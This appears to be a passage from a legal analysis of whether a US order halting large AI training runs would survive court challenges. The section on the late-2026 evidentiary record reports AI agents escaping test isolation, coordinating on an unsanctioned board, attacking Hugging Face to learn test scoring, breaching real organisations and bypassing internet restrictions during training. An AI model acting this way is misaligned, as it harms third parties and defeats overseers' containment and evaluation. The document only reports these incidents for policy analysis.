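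IEEPA comes closer to a clear statement because it uses the word "prohibit". Even a strict judge could accept that it authorizes a ban on training in a foreign-owned data centre. But IEEPA also requires a foreign interest, so it does not authorize a ban on a run that uses American-owned chips and has no such interest.

The doctrine may give a developer no help against clause 3, because a lack of clear authorization would not satisfy the strict ultra vires test for challenges to export controls. Commerce could also argue that controlling foreign access to sensitive technology is its ordinary business. It could cite its June 2026 letter to Anthropic as a precedent, though that precedent is recent and untested.

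## Whether emergencies and national security change the test

The government could also argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to the model order, because the President would be responding to a national security emergency. Trump's lawyers made similar arguments for his tariffs in *Learning Resources* and lost. But only three justices answered those arguments, and part of their answer was that tariffs are taxes, which a training ban is not.

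### The tariffs and the votes

In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April another over the trade deficit. He used IEEPA to impose tariffs in response to each. The drug tariffs began at 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10% on most Chinese goods. The deficit tariffs were at least 10% on goods from every trading partner and higher for dozens of countries. Trump changed the rates often. Within about a week of setting the deficit tariff on Chinese goods at 34%, he raised it to 84% and then to 125%, which brought the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%.

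On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review, and the ruling led to a large refund program. The six justices in the majority agreed on the ordinary meaning of the Act's nine verbs but disagreed about whether they needed the major questions doctrine.

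| Justices | Vote | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Against the tariffs | Ordinary reading, and no clear authorization for a major power |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Against the tariffs | Ordinary reading alone |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | For the tariffs | The Act authorizes tariffs clearly, and the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), only the parts of Roberts's opinion that six justices joined are binding precedent. His discussion of the major questions doctrine had three votes, so it is a plurality opinion that lower courts may follow but don't have to.

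In that discussion Roberts cited the government's own estimates to show that the question was major. The government had said that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and that trade agreements reached because of them could be worth $15 trillion. Roberts also pointed out that when Congress lets a President impose tariffs, it limits them. One trade law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days. The government's reading of IEEPA would have let a President ignore such limits by declaring an emergency.

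Kagan thought the doctrine unnecessary. She paired each of IEEPA's nine verbs with each of the 11 kinds of dealing they apply to, such as "use" and "transfer", and found that none of the 98 combinations besides the disputed one raises revenue. Jackson added that the congressional committee reports on IEEPA describe a power to freeze and control foreign property. The Regulatory Review notes that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have ruled differently without the doctrine. The case therefore does little to help predict what the Court would do if the doctrine and the ordinary reading led to different results, as they might for clause 2 of the model order.

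In dissent, Kavanaugh accepted that the tariffs were a major question but thought IEEPA authorized them clearly enough. President Nixon put a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and a specialized appeals court upheld it under an older law that used the words "regulate" and "importation". Congress then reused those words in IEEPA. Kavanaugh also cited *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court let the government require health care workers to be vaccinated under a general power over patient safety that does not mention vaccines.

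The government could use both arguments to defend a halt. It could cite the Korean War ban on color television sets in place of Nixon's tariff, and *Missouri* shows that the Court does not always require explicit wording. But Gorsuch's reply about Nixon's tariff also applies to the television ban. He wrote that Nixon's tariff was the only such use in the 85 years since Congress adopted the wording, and that the Supreme Court had never reviewed it. *Missouri* involved health care facilities, on which the government already imposed many safety conditions. The government has not routinely decided which computing work a company may do.

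### The proposed exception for emergencies

In *Learning Resources*, the government argued that courts should read emergency statutes broadly, because Congress cannot predict the next emergency and deliberately uses general language. On this view, a judge who requires specific language defeats the statute's purpose. The argument has clear appeal for AI, since Congress could not have anticipated training runs in 1950.

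Roberts answered that the Court had rejected almost the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, when Biden's lawyers defended student loan cancellation. He also repeated Justice Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

Gorsuch found an older example in *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841). The manager of an English mine had borrowed money on his employer's credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that a power to manage the mine did not include a power to borrow, even in a case of necessity.

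The rejection of an emergency exception got only three votes, but Roberts relied on a passage in *Nebraska* that had a majority, which makes the rejection more secure. Kavanaugh did not adopt the exception either. He stressed that Congress wanted IEEPA to be flexible, but he voted to uphold the tariffs because the text was clear and the case concerned foreign affairs.

The exception would fit the Defense Production Act badly anyway. Title I does not currently require an emergency, and Presidents use it in ordinary times, so the government could hardly claim that Congress wrote it only for crises. The argument would fit better if the DPA Modernization Act passed and limited Title I mainly to declared emergencies, but *Nebraska* would still be an obstacle.

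### The proposed exception for foreign affairs

Kavanaugh first proposed a foreign affairs exception to the major questions doctrine in June 2025, in a concurring opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a federal fund for phone and internet subsidies. He wrote that the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in "national security or foreign policy contexts", where Congress usually wants the President to have substantial authority and flexibility. He developed the argument at length in *Learning Resources*, where Thomas and Alito joined him.

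Kavanaugh thought the Court's two justifications for the doctrine, the separation of powers and a practical sense of what Congress means, were both much weaker in foreign affairs. On the separation of powers, he relied on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), which upheld a presidential ban on selling arms to Bolivia and Paraguay while they were at war. The Court said in that case that Congress may give the President much more discretion abroad than at home. On what Congress means, he argued that it writes foreign affairs laws broadly because it wants the President to be able to respond to events, and that it can write them narrowly when it prefers.

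He added that the Court had never applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), it let the military detain an American who had fought for the Taliban, although the law authorizing force after the attacks of 11 September 2001 did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore*, the Iran claims case, it upheld the president's actions with even less support from Congress. Tariffs have large effects inside the United States, but Kavanaugh thought most foreign policy does too, and he considered tariffs plainly a foreign policy tool. In August 2025, for example, Trump put a tariff on India for importing Russian oil, and he reduced it in February 2026 after India, according to the government, promised to stop.

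Roberts agreed that the President has some independent power over foreign affairs, and that Congress may want to give him flexibility in many national security matters. But the government had conceded that the President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. The Constitution gives that power to Congress alone, so Roberts would not expect Congress to give it up in vague words, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". That phrase leaves open whether the doctrine applies to sanctions or export controls.

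Gorsuch, writing for himself, proposed a more general test, under which the doctrine does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers and may apply with less force when his powers overlap with those of Congress, as they do over the armed forces. *Hamdi* and *Dames & Moore* fit this test, because detaining enemy fighters is part of waging war and the Court thought the President had some independent power to settle claims with foreign governments. Gorsuch also worried that Kavanaugh's exception had no clear limit. Climate change and COVID-19 were global problems, yet the Court had applied the doctrine to rules about both. Kavanaugh replied that lawyers have never agreed on which powers are "inherent" in the presidency, so a test that depends on them would be chaotic.

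Callahan (2026), in *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open*, reads the decision more broadly, concluding that foreign affairs is "not a safe harbor" and that challengers can now raise the major questions doctrine against sanctions and export restrictions. A developer could raise it, but would be relying on three votes and on an opinion that expressly sets other foreign affairs powers aside.

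### Regulating an industry at home

Clauses 1 and 2 of the model order regulate what American companies may do inside the United States. After *Youngstown*, it is hard to argue that the President shares Congress's power over private industry, so the doctrine would apply in full to both clauses under Gorsuch's test.

Part of Roberts's opinion would not help the developer. He wrote that the major questions doctrine applies "with particular force" to Congress's power over taxing and spending, and a training ban raises no money. But the Court has also applied the doctrine outside taxing and spending, to emission limits for power plants in *West Virginia* and to a workplace safety rule on vaccination in *NFIB*.

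The government would therefore emphasize national security, presenting the halt as a defense measure even though every restricted company is American. Kavanaugh's 2025 concurrence refers to "national security or foreign policy", which suggests that national security alone might be enough.

But most of Kavanaugh's reasons concern dealings with other countries. *Curtiss-Wright* allows the President more discretion only in external affairs. Kavanaugh also quoted the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who observe that IEEPA relates "directly and expressly" to foreign affairs. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, mostly regulates domestic contracts and factories. A developer in Virginia challenging the order would quote Kavanaugh's remark that the tariffs "do not apply to goods produced in America".

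The government would have a better claim to the exception if the halt carried out an agreement with another country. Suppose the President and China's leader agreed that both countries would stop training runs above 10^27 operations. Negotiating with a foreign government is the President's own power, so Gorsuch might apply the doctrine less strictly, and the case would fall much closer to Kavanaugh's examples. The agreement might also persuade a judge to read "allocate" in the Defense Production Act more broadly. But the President would still need that Act or another statute to bind American companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that President George W. Bush could not, on his own authority, make an international court's judgment binding on Texas courts.

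### Whether the doctrine binds the President himself

Before *Learning Resources*, appeals courts hearing challenges to Biden's vaccine mandate for federal contractors disagreed about whether the doctrine applies to a President. The government's lawyers argued that the doctrine restrains unelected agencies, while voters can hold a President to account directly. The Fifth Circuit applied the doctrine to the mandate in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022). The Ninth Circuit accepted the government's argument in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but it vacated that ruling after the mandate ended.

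*Learning Resources* makes the Ninth Circuit's position difficult to defend. As Callahan points out, the plurality applied the doctrine to the President's own action. Kavanaugh didn't claim an exemption for Presidents either. He used Nixon's tariff to argue that Trump had the clear authorization the doctrine requires. So all six justices who accept the doctrine tested a President's own orders against it, although three of them thought the orders satisfied it. Because those three dissented, no majority has decided the point, and a lower court could still follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

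The trade court's later rulings on Trump's replacement tariff and on small parcels were both about imports, so they do not show how judges will treat a President who regulates a domestic industry. The small-parcels ruling, which Trump won, is consistent with reading *Learning Resources* as a decision about taxes that left IEEPA's other powers alone.

Nobody doubts that the doctrine applies to departments, so the dispute would matter for a halt only if the President bypassed the Commerce Department and imposed the ban himself by proclamation, as he did with Harvard's foreign students.

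### How the justices might vote on a halt

These opinions allow a rough forecast for three kinds of order. The forecast is an inference, since no justice has ruled on an order to stop AI development, and it assumes that the nine justices who decided the tariff case are still on the Court when a challenge reaches it.

| Justices | Training ban under the Defense Production Act | Ban on foreign access under export controls | Disconnecting machines during an attack |
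|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Against | Uncertain | For |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Leaning against | Leaning against | Probably for |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Thomas against, the others uncertain | For | For |

For a domestic training ban, Roberts and Gorsuch would look for clear authorization in the Defense Production Act and probably not find it. Barrett would look for the Act's most natural reading in context. She has said that clues less obvious than an explicit grant can be enough to show authorization, but past use of the allocation power weighs against reading the Act to allow a ban.

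Thomas would probably join them for a different reason. In his separate dissent, he argues that Congress may hand the President its powers over foreign trade, but may not let him make the rules that decide when people lose their liberty or property, however clearly it writes the law. He counts the regulation of interstate commerce among the powers Congress may not hand over. One of his authorities is the *Case of Proclamations* (1611), in which Chief Justice Coke held that the King could not forbid new buildings in London by proclamation. A presidential order against large training runs, backed by a prison term, would resemble that proclamation.

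That would make four votes against clause 1, and the developer would need one more. It would most likely come from Kagan's group, because the ordinary meaning of "allocate" favors the developer. But Kagan and Sotomayor voted to uphold the eviction ban, the workplace vaccine rule and the loan cancellation, and Jackson joined them on the loans. Gorsuch accused all three of reading IEEPA more strictly than they had read the laws behind those policies. Kagan answered that her method will sometimes favor the executive and sometimes not, because Congress writes laws in different ways. The ordinary reading of clause 2 could favor either side, so these three might well be the government's best hope there. Kavanaugh and Alito could vote either way, depending on whether they treated the halt as national security policy or as regulation of an American industry.

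The government would start with three votes for Clause 3, which is aimed at foreign access, and would need two more. Kavanaugh and Alito would read the export control law without the major questions doctrine, and Thomas thinks Congress may delegate its power over foreign trade completely. Roberts has left himself room to agree. Gorsuch is harder to predict. He cited a scholar's view that the President has no independent power to regulate foreign commerce, but he might see an overlap with the President's military powers if the order was meant to keep models away from foreign armies. Barrett, like Kagan's group, would focus on the text, and the government has trouble showing that using a model over the internet is a "release" of technology. The government would still be more likely to win, because the strict test for ultra vires claims could decide the case before the justices had to determine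 the best reading of the law.

**An order after an attack by an AI system.** If the President ordered the military to disconnect data centres from which an AI system was attacking power grids, the major questions doctrine probably would not apply. Gorsuch says it does not apply when the President uses only his own constitutional powers. Kavanaugh would compare the order to *Hamdi*, especially if Congress had already authorized force, since disconnecting the attacking machines would be an ordinary part of using force. Kagan's opinion in the tariff case deals only with reading statutes, so the forecast for her and the justices who joined her rests on older precedents about repelling attacks.

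The votes would change if the President used the attack to justify the model order's 12-month ban. The main opinion in *Hamdi* approved detention in "narrow circumstances" as a basic part of fighting a war, and a year-long ban on large training runs is not narrow. Roberts's concern about emergencies would also return. On the legal arguments, the result should be close to that for any other domestic training ban. The timing could still help the government, because few judges would want to be responsible for restarting large training runs a month after an AI system had shut down a power grid. The Regulatory Review also observes that the Court has generally upheld Trump's actions, even bold ones.

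## Checking delegation, evidence and procedure

Even if a court held that the Defense Production Act lets the President stop large training runs, a developer could argue that Congress may not delegate that much power, that the evidence does not justify the Commerce Department's rule, or that the department skipped a required step. The developer would also bring free-speech, property and vagueness claims, which the court would decide separately.

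### Whether Congress may hand over this power

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Congress may not delegate it. But Congress can leave choices to officials if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them, a standard from a 1928 tariff case. Judges consider whether Congress made clear the policy to pursue and the limits of the power, and whether a court could tell if an official had exceeded those limits.

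The Supreme Court's latest major application is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges phone companies a share of their revenue, 25.2% in one quarter of 2022, to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The law sets no cap and requires only that the payments be "sufficient". A consumer group argued that a law raising money needs a numerical limit.

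Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, disagreed. She wrote that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, since someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not order 500 boxes of pizza. The law also specified who should benefit and which services they should get. She added that a cap can be meaningless, because a law letting the commission collect up to $5 trillion would have passed the group's test.

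The Court has found only two statutes that gave too little guidance, both in 1935. One of them, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, resembles a power to halt development, because it let the President ban certain shipments of petroleum without saying when or why he should. The other let him approve codes of competition for whole industries. But the Court has upheld laws that tell agencies to act in the "public interest", and the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the test for adequate guidance "remarkably lax".

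Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act would probably survive a delegation challenge. It lets the President allocate only materials, services and facilities, and only to promote the national defense, a term Congress has defined. In *Lichter v. United States* (1948), the Court upheld a more loosely worded law that let officials recover "excessive profits" from war contractors and at first did not define the term. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), thinks the limit on delegation is even weaker in national security cases.

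If the court accepts that "allocate" covers forbidding one use of a building without sending its capacity elsewhere, the developer's best reply would be that the word no longer limits the President much. Under that reading, he could close any business whose product might endanger the power grid. Kagan's opinion repeats that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole economy. The 10^27 threshold and the 12-month limit would not help the government, because the Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that an agency cannot rescue a law that lacks guidance by adopting limits of its own.

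Even so, judges are more likely to respond to this worry by reading a statute narrowly than by striking it down. Four justices chose a narrow reading in *Industrial Union v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a case about workplace benzene. The delegation argument would therefore help the developer most in the earlier dispute over the meaning of "allocate".

The exceptions in clause 4 raise a separate problem if Commerce lets outsiders decide when they apply. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. In 2025 it upheld the role of the private company that runs the phone fund because the company only advises the FCC. Commerce could ask an auditor to assess a proposed training run, but could not let a panel of rival developers decide whether it qualifies.

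The Court does not look likely to adopt a stricter test soon. Only Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research*. In June 2026 the Court refused to hear a Georgia refrigerant company's challenge to a law that requires an 85% cut in hydrofluorocarbon use by 2036, though such a refusal sets no precedent. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* describes the refusal as a missed chance to change or replace the intelligible-principle test, and Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*, writes that the justices avoided a broader fight.

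Another petition bears more directly on a halt because it concerns criminal penalties. Prosecutors charged Gregory Pheasant with riding a dirt bike on federal land at night without a taillight, a crime under an agency's rule. He argues that Congress must give clearer guidance when breaking such a rule is a crime. Breaking a Title I order is also a crime. The Ninth Circuit rejected his argument in February 2025, and he asked the justices for review a year later, according to the Supreme Court's docket, *Gregory W. Pheasant, Petitioner v. United States* (2026). The Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes*, which supports him, reported in October 2026 that the justices were about to consider the petition. If they adopted his test, section 101(a) would be more vulnerable because it lets the President decide what conduct to forbid. Farber's *Gorsuch is (Partly)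 Right* (2026) agrees with Gorsuch that broad emergency and security delegations invite abuse but rejects his solution.

### How closely a judge would check the evidence

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the government had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would save many lives. The Court sent the decision back because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must look at the relevant data, connect the facts to its choice and deal with important objections and obvious alternatives. The judge may not substitute her own preferred policy.

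Courts apply this review most leniently to predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court let nuclear regulators assume that stored waste would never leak, because they had disclosed and weighed the uncertainty. An agency may also rely on its own qualified experts when specialists disagree. Commerce would have to explain why it thinks a model above 10^27 operations would be dangerous, but it would not have to prove it.

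Courts defer to the government even more on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court upheld a ban on entry by nationals of several countries, most of them majority-Muslim, and declined to examine how persuasive the President's reasons were. But the law in that case let him exclude foreigners whenever he found their entry harmful, and courts have long deferred to Presidents on immigration. The proclamation also followed a worldwide review by several agencies.

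The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) comes closer to a technology ban. Congress had forbidden American companies to distribute the app unless its Chinese parent gave up control. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data. The Court said the government could act on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence before any harm had occurred, and it gave the government's "informed judgment" substantial respect.

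A developer could distinguish the case. The justices were reviewing, under the First Amendment, an Act of Congress that the House had passed by 352 votes to 65. They stressed that their ruling was narrow and that the ban was conditional. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, relied on years of study and of failed negotiations over milder measures. If the President issued the model order a few weeks after an incident, it would lack both.

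The Court also decided the TikTok case without using the government's classified evidence, and Gorsuch warned that secret evidence denies the other side a chance to show it is untrue. Commerce's most alarming material might well come from the National Security Agency's classified tests. IEEPA expressly lets a judge read classified evidence in private, but Title I of the Defense Production Act has no such provision. Commerce would do better to build a public record that is strong enough without the classified evidence.

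### What the record could contain in late 2026

The most striking item is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which its agents, AI systems that act on their own, were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

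Other laboratories have had similar failures. Three Anthropic models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

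Official tests point to a trend of newer models carrying out more unrequested attacks, though the evidence covers only two models in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off the cybersecurity filters on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ran it in a simulation. Astra carried out an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The public version of Astra has the filters on.

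Forecasts of superintelligence itself vary much more. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. The median expert surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected human-level AI, under a demanding definition, in 2050 if it arrives this century. The institute says recent test results suggest its experts are underestimating progress.

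| Evidence | When the danger arose | Measure it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches | Testing finished or nearly finished models | Isolation and monitoring rules for tests |
| OpenAI's September incident | Training | Limits on internet and tool access during training |
| UK tests of Astra | Simulated use without filters | Testing and filters before release |
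| Forecasts of self-improving AI | Future training | A broad halt |

Only the forecasts directly support stopping every large run, and they are the most contested part of the record. The developer would also point out that the model order would not stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face from operating. OpenAI's pause covered the use of existing models but not training without tools. A judge could fairly ask why the government chose a measure so different from that of the company most familiar with the problem.

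The government's best answer is that the narrower controls failed. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents in July, and another agent still got out after two months of extra precautions. If the most experienced companies cannot contain their present models, Commerce could reasonably decide not to let them train stronger ones until they can. That argument justifies a pause better than a fixed ban, because it implies that a developer with proven containment should get an exception. A halt with that exception would have a decent chance of surviving review of the evidence.

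But evidence of danger would do little to support an order under the Defense Production Act. The government's strongest reading of the Act, under clause 2, requires a military use for the chips, and almost nothing in this record concerns a military shortage. If Commerce claimed a shortage while the President gave speeches about superintelligence, the developer would cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Court in that case rejected the department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. An agency may have unstated motives as well as its stated one, but real defense programs would have to support the shortage claim.

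### Comments, emergencies and the choice of threshold

Notice and comment, the ordinary way to make a rule, also requires an agency to publish the data behind its proposal and answer significant comments. Commerce's rules for clauses 1 and 2 would go through a similar process under section 709 of the Defense Production Act, which provides 30 days for comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule because the agency had probably not adequately answered comments about what would happen if some states dropped out.

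The Administrative Procedure Act lets most agencies issue a rule without prior comment when they have "good cause", meaning that the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. Section 709's test of urgent and compelling circumstances is similar, so a judge would probably look to the good-cause cases. Courts read the exception narrowly and expect specific evidence. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the agency claimed that a subsidy fund was about to run out of money, but the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because the agency had not shown when that would happen. But in *Biden v. Missouri* the Supreme Court accepted that waiting for comments on the vaccine rule for health care workers would cost lives during the coming winter, even though officials had taken two months to write the rule.

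Commerce would argue that a 30-day comment period would encourage developers to start runs before the ban. On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, a run begun on the day of the proposal would be about a quarter finished when comments closed, and Commerce could still stop it. A cluster ten times as large would finish the same run in under 12 days. The argument therefore depends on how much computing power developers have, which Commerce could establish in advance with section 705 reports. If Commerce issued the rule in January 2027 and justified it only by the Hugging Face attack, a court would also ask why it had waited six months.

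Commerce would also have to explain why it set the threshold at 10^27 operations, which is ten times Biden's reporting threshold and a hundred times the Treasury's threshold for Chinese investments. Judges accept that any numerical line is partly arbitrary and ask only whether it falls within a reasonable range. The obvious evidence is how many operations went into the models behind the 2026 incidents. If they took fewer than 10^27, the rule would permit more models like them, and Commerce would be relying on a prediction about larger ones. If they took more, the rule would forbid new models no larger than some already on sale. Commerce could defend either position as long as it is open about which one it is taking.

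Commenters would say that better training methods will soon make the threshold obsolete, and that a smaller model can be dangerous if it has tools and runs as many copies. Commerce could reply that it need not solve the whole problem at once, but it should promise to review the threshold during the year. It would also have to explain why the halt lasts 12 months rather than three, weigh the cost to developers, and publish a standard for exceptions. Without that standard, two companies with the same safeguards could get different answers, and the refused company would have an easy case against Commerce.

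Losing on evidence or procedure hurts the government less in the long run than losing on the meaning of the statute, because Commerce can reissue the rule with better reasons. The travel ban that the Supreme Court upheld in 2018 was Trump's third version, issued about eight months after the first, and courts had blocked much of the first two. Eight months is enough time for a developer with 100,000 chips to complete two runs of 10^27 operations.

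## Asking for a quick stop to the order

The model order covers one year, and it could be in force for most of that year before a developer won its case. The developer would therefore ask for interim relief, a court order that suspends a policy while the case continues.

### From the trial judge to the Supreme Court

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, which a district judge can issue within days or hours. It lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once. A judge in Seattle issued one against the executive order on birthright citizenship three days after Trump signed it.

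A preliminary injunction takes longer because both sides first file evidence and usually argue at a hearing. It lasts until the judge decides the case, but the side that loses the injunction ruling can appeal it immediately.

If the government lost, it would ask for a stay pending appeal, which would suspend the judge's injunction and bring the halt back into force. It would normally ask the trial judge first, then the appeals court, then the Supreme Court. Judges may also grant an administrative stay, a short pause that gives a higher court time to consider the request. When Judge Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March 2026, she allowed seven days for this, according to Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*.

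Emergency applications to the Supreme Court go on the interim docket, also called the shadow docket. The justices see limited briefing, usually hear no argument and often give little or no explanation, as SCOTUSblog's *Interim Docket* describes. Even so, Justice Gorsuch criticized district judges in 2025 for not following interim rulings in similar cases, so an early Supreme Court ruling on the halt would influence every other challenge to it.

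### The four factors and the bond

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), an applicant for a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of harms favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a court could not put it right later, usually because money would not be enough or the applicant could not recover any.

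The developer has to satisfy the factors to get an injunction. If the government then asks for a stay, which would suspend the injunction, the test is similar, but the government has to satisfy it.

The facts of *Winter* would help the government. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court said that a mere possibility of harm was not enough, and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interest in protecting the whales anyway. A developer would answer that the Navy was training its own sailors, not regulating a private company.

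A federal rule also requires whoever wins an early court order to post a bond covering the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. The judge decides what amount is proper. Judges often set a token sum in suits against the government, though Trump told agencies in March 2025 to demand more substantial bonds. A frontier developer could afford a large bond, but the money would not repair the disaster the government fears.

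### Lost time against a run that cannot be undone

To show irreparable harm, the developer would first point to its idle chips. At the $4.8 million a day estimated earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips, six months would cost about $875 million if the chips had no other use. The developer could not recover that loss under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not allow money damages. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, holding that financial losses count as irreparable if the company has no way to recover them. It would be even harder to win back researchers who left for foreign laboratories and customers who followed them.

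The government would reply that the halt binds every American developer equally, so no domestic rival could take those customers with a larger new model. It could add that a run is lawful until it passes 10^27 operations. A developer with 100,000 chips could train for nearly four months before the order stopped it, which would give the court time to hold a proper hearing. The developer would answer that it makes no sense to start a run it can't legally finish, because engineers plan the training schedule around the run's full length.

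The government's own claim of harm is that nobody can undo a dangerous training run. A developer with a million chips could finish the forbidden run within the 14 days of a single temporary restraining order. Once the weights exist, someone can copy or steal them, and the staff will remember how they made them.

The developer would argue that finishing a model does not mean releasing it. A judge could order the developer to keep the weights locked up or delete them if the government won.

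In Anthropic's two cases, judges considered similar claims and reached different results. Judge Lin thought the measures did not fit the security concern. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon distrusted Claude, it "could just stop using Claude". The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation it was reviewing. Without deciding who was likely to win, it weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war.

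A halt would harm a whole industry, and an injunction against the halt would not force the military to buy anything. But a judge who read the D.C. Circuit's order would notice how much weight that court gave the government's national security interest.

### Weighing a catastrophe that may never happen

Judge Richard Posner reduced the balance to a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A court should grant the injunction if

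P × H(developer) > (1 − P) × H(government)

P is the probability that the developer will win the case. H(developer) is the developer's loss if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and H(government) is the government's loss if the judge wrongly grants it.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the order is unlawful, that waiting would cost the developer $5 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The left side is 80% of $5 billion, or $4 billion. The right side is 20% of $10 trillion, or $2 trillion, times the probability that training during the lawsuit causes a catastrophe. The two sides are equal when that probability is 0.2%, or one in 500. With these invented figures, the court would leave the order in force if the probability were one in 100 and pause it if the probability were one in 1,000. Experts disagree about the danger by far more than that.

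If the feared loss is human extinction, almost any probability of it favors the government. An official could then defeat any injunction by alleging a large enough disaster.

Courts have mostly avoided weighing the harms on each side. In 2008 two men asked a federal judge in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a physics machine near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court later called the fear speculative. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, the government said that its vaccine-or-test rule would save more than 6,500 lives, while the challengers said it would cost billions of dollars. The Supreme Court said that weighing those claims was not its role, and it blocked the rule as probably unlawful.

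On that reasoning, a judge who is nearly certain that the halt is unlawful should suspend it no matter how frightening the evidence is, because Congress is responsible for deciding how much risk to accept. The formula gives the same result because it counts the danger only if the order proves lawful. The weakness of this position is that Congress could not pass a law after human extinction.

A judge could narrow the question to how much danger this particular training run would add before the court rules, rather than how dangerous superintelligence would be. She could also attach conditions to the injunction, such as requiring the developer to keep the model off the internet, give Commerce test results at fixed points in the run, and let nobody use the finished model until the case ends. These conditions would reduce the risk of a disaster while still sparing the developer most of the delay.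 Some risk would remain, since OpenAI's agent got around internet restrictions during training in September 2026. If the government showed that a developer could not contain its models, the judge would have good reason to refuse that developer the injunction.

### Harm to the government

The government might not have to prove any danger to get a stay of an injunction against the order. In a 2012 opinion, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court stops it from carrying out a law its representatives passed. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court found irreparable harm in injunctions that protected people who had not sued. In *The Regrettable Rebirth of "Irreparable Harm to the Government"*, Yaradi (2026) argues that the justices have since stretched both ideas to cover almost any injunction against the executive. The government lost five of the 25 interim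 decisions he counts on the Trump administration's actions in 2025.

That record overstates the government's chances in a case about a halt, because the government chooses which losses to take to the Supreme Court. According to an analysis Yaradi cites, courts had granted at least a partial injunction in about 85% of cases against executive orders by mid-2025, but the administration had filed only 32 applications with the Court by March 2026.

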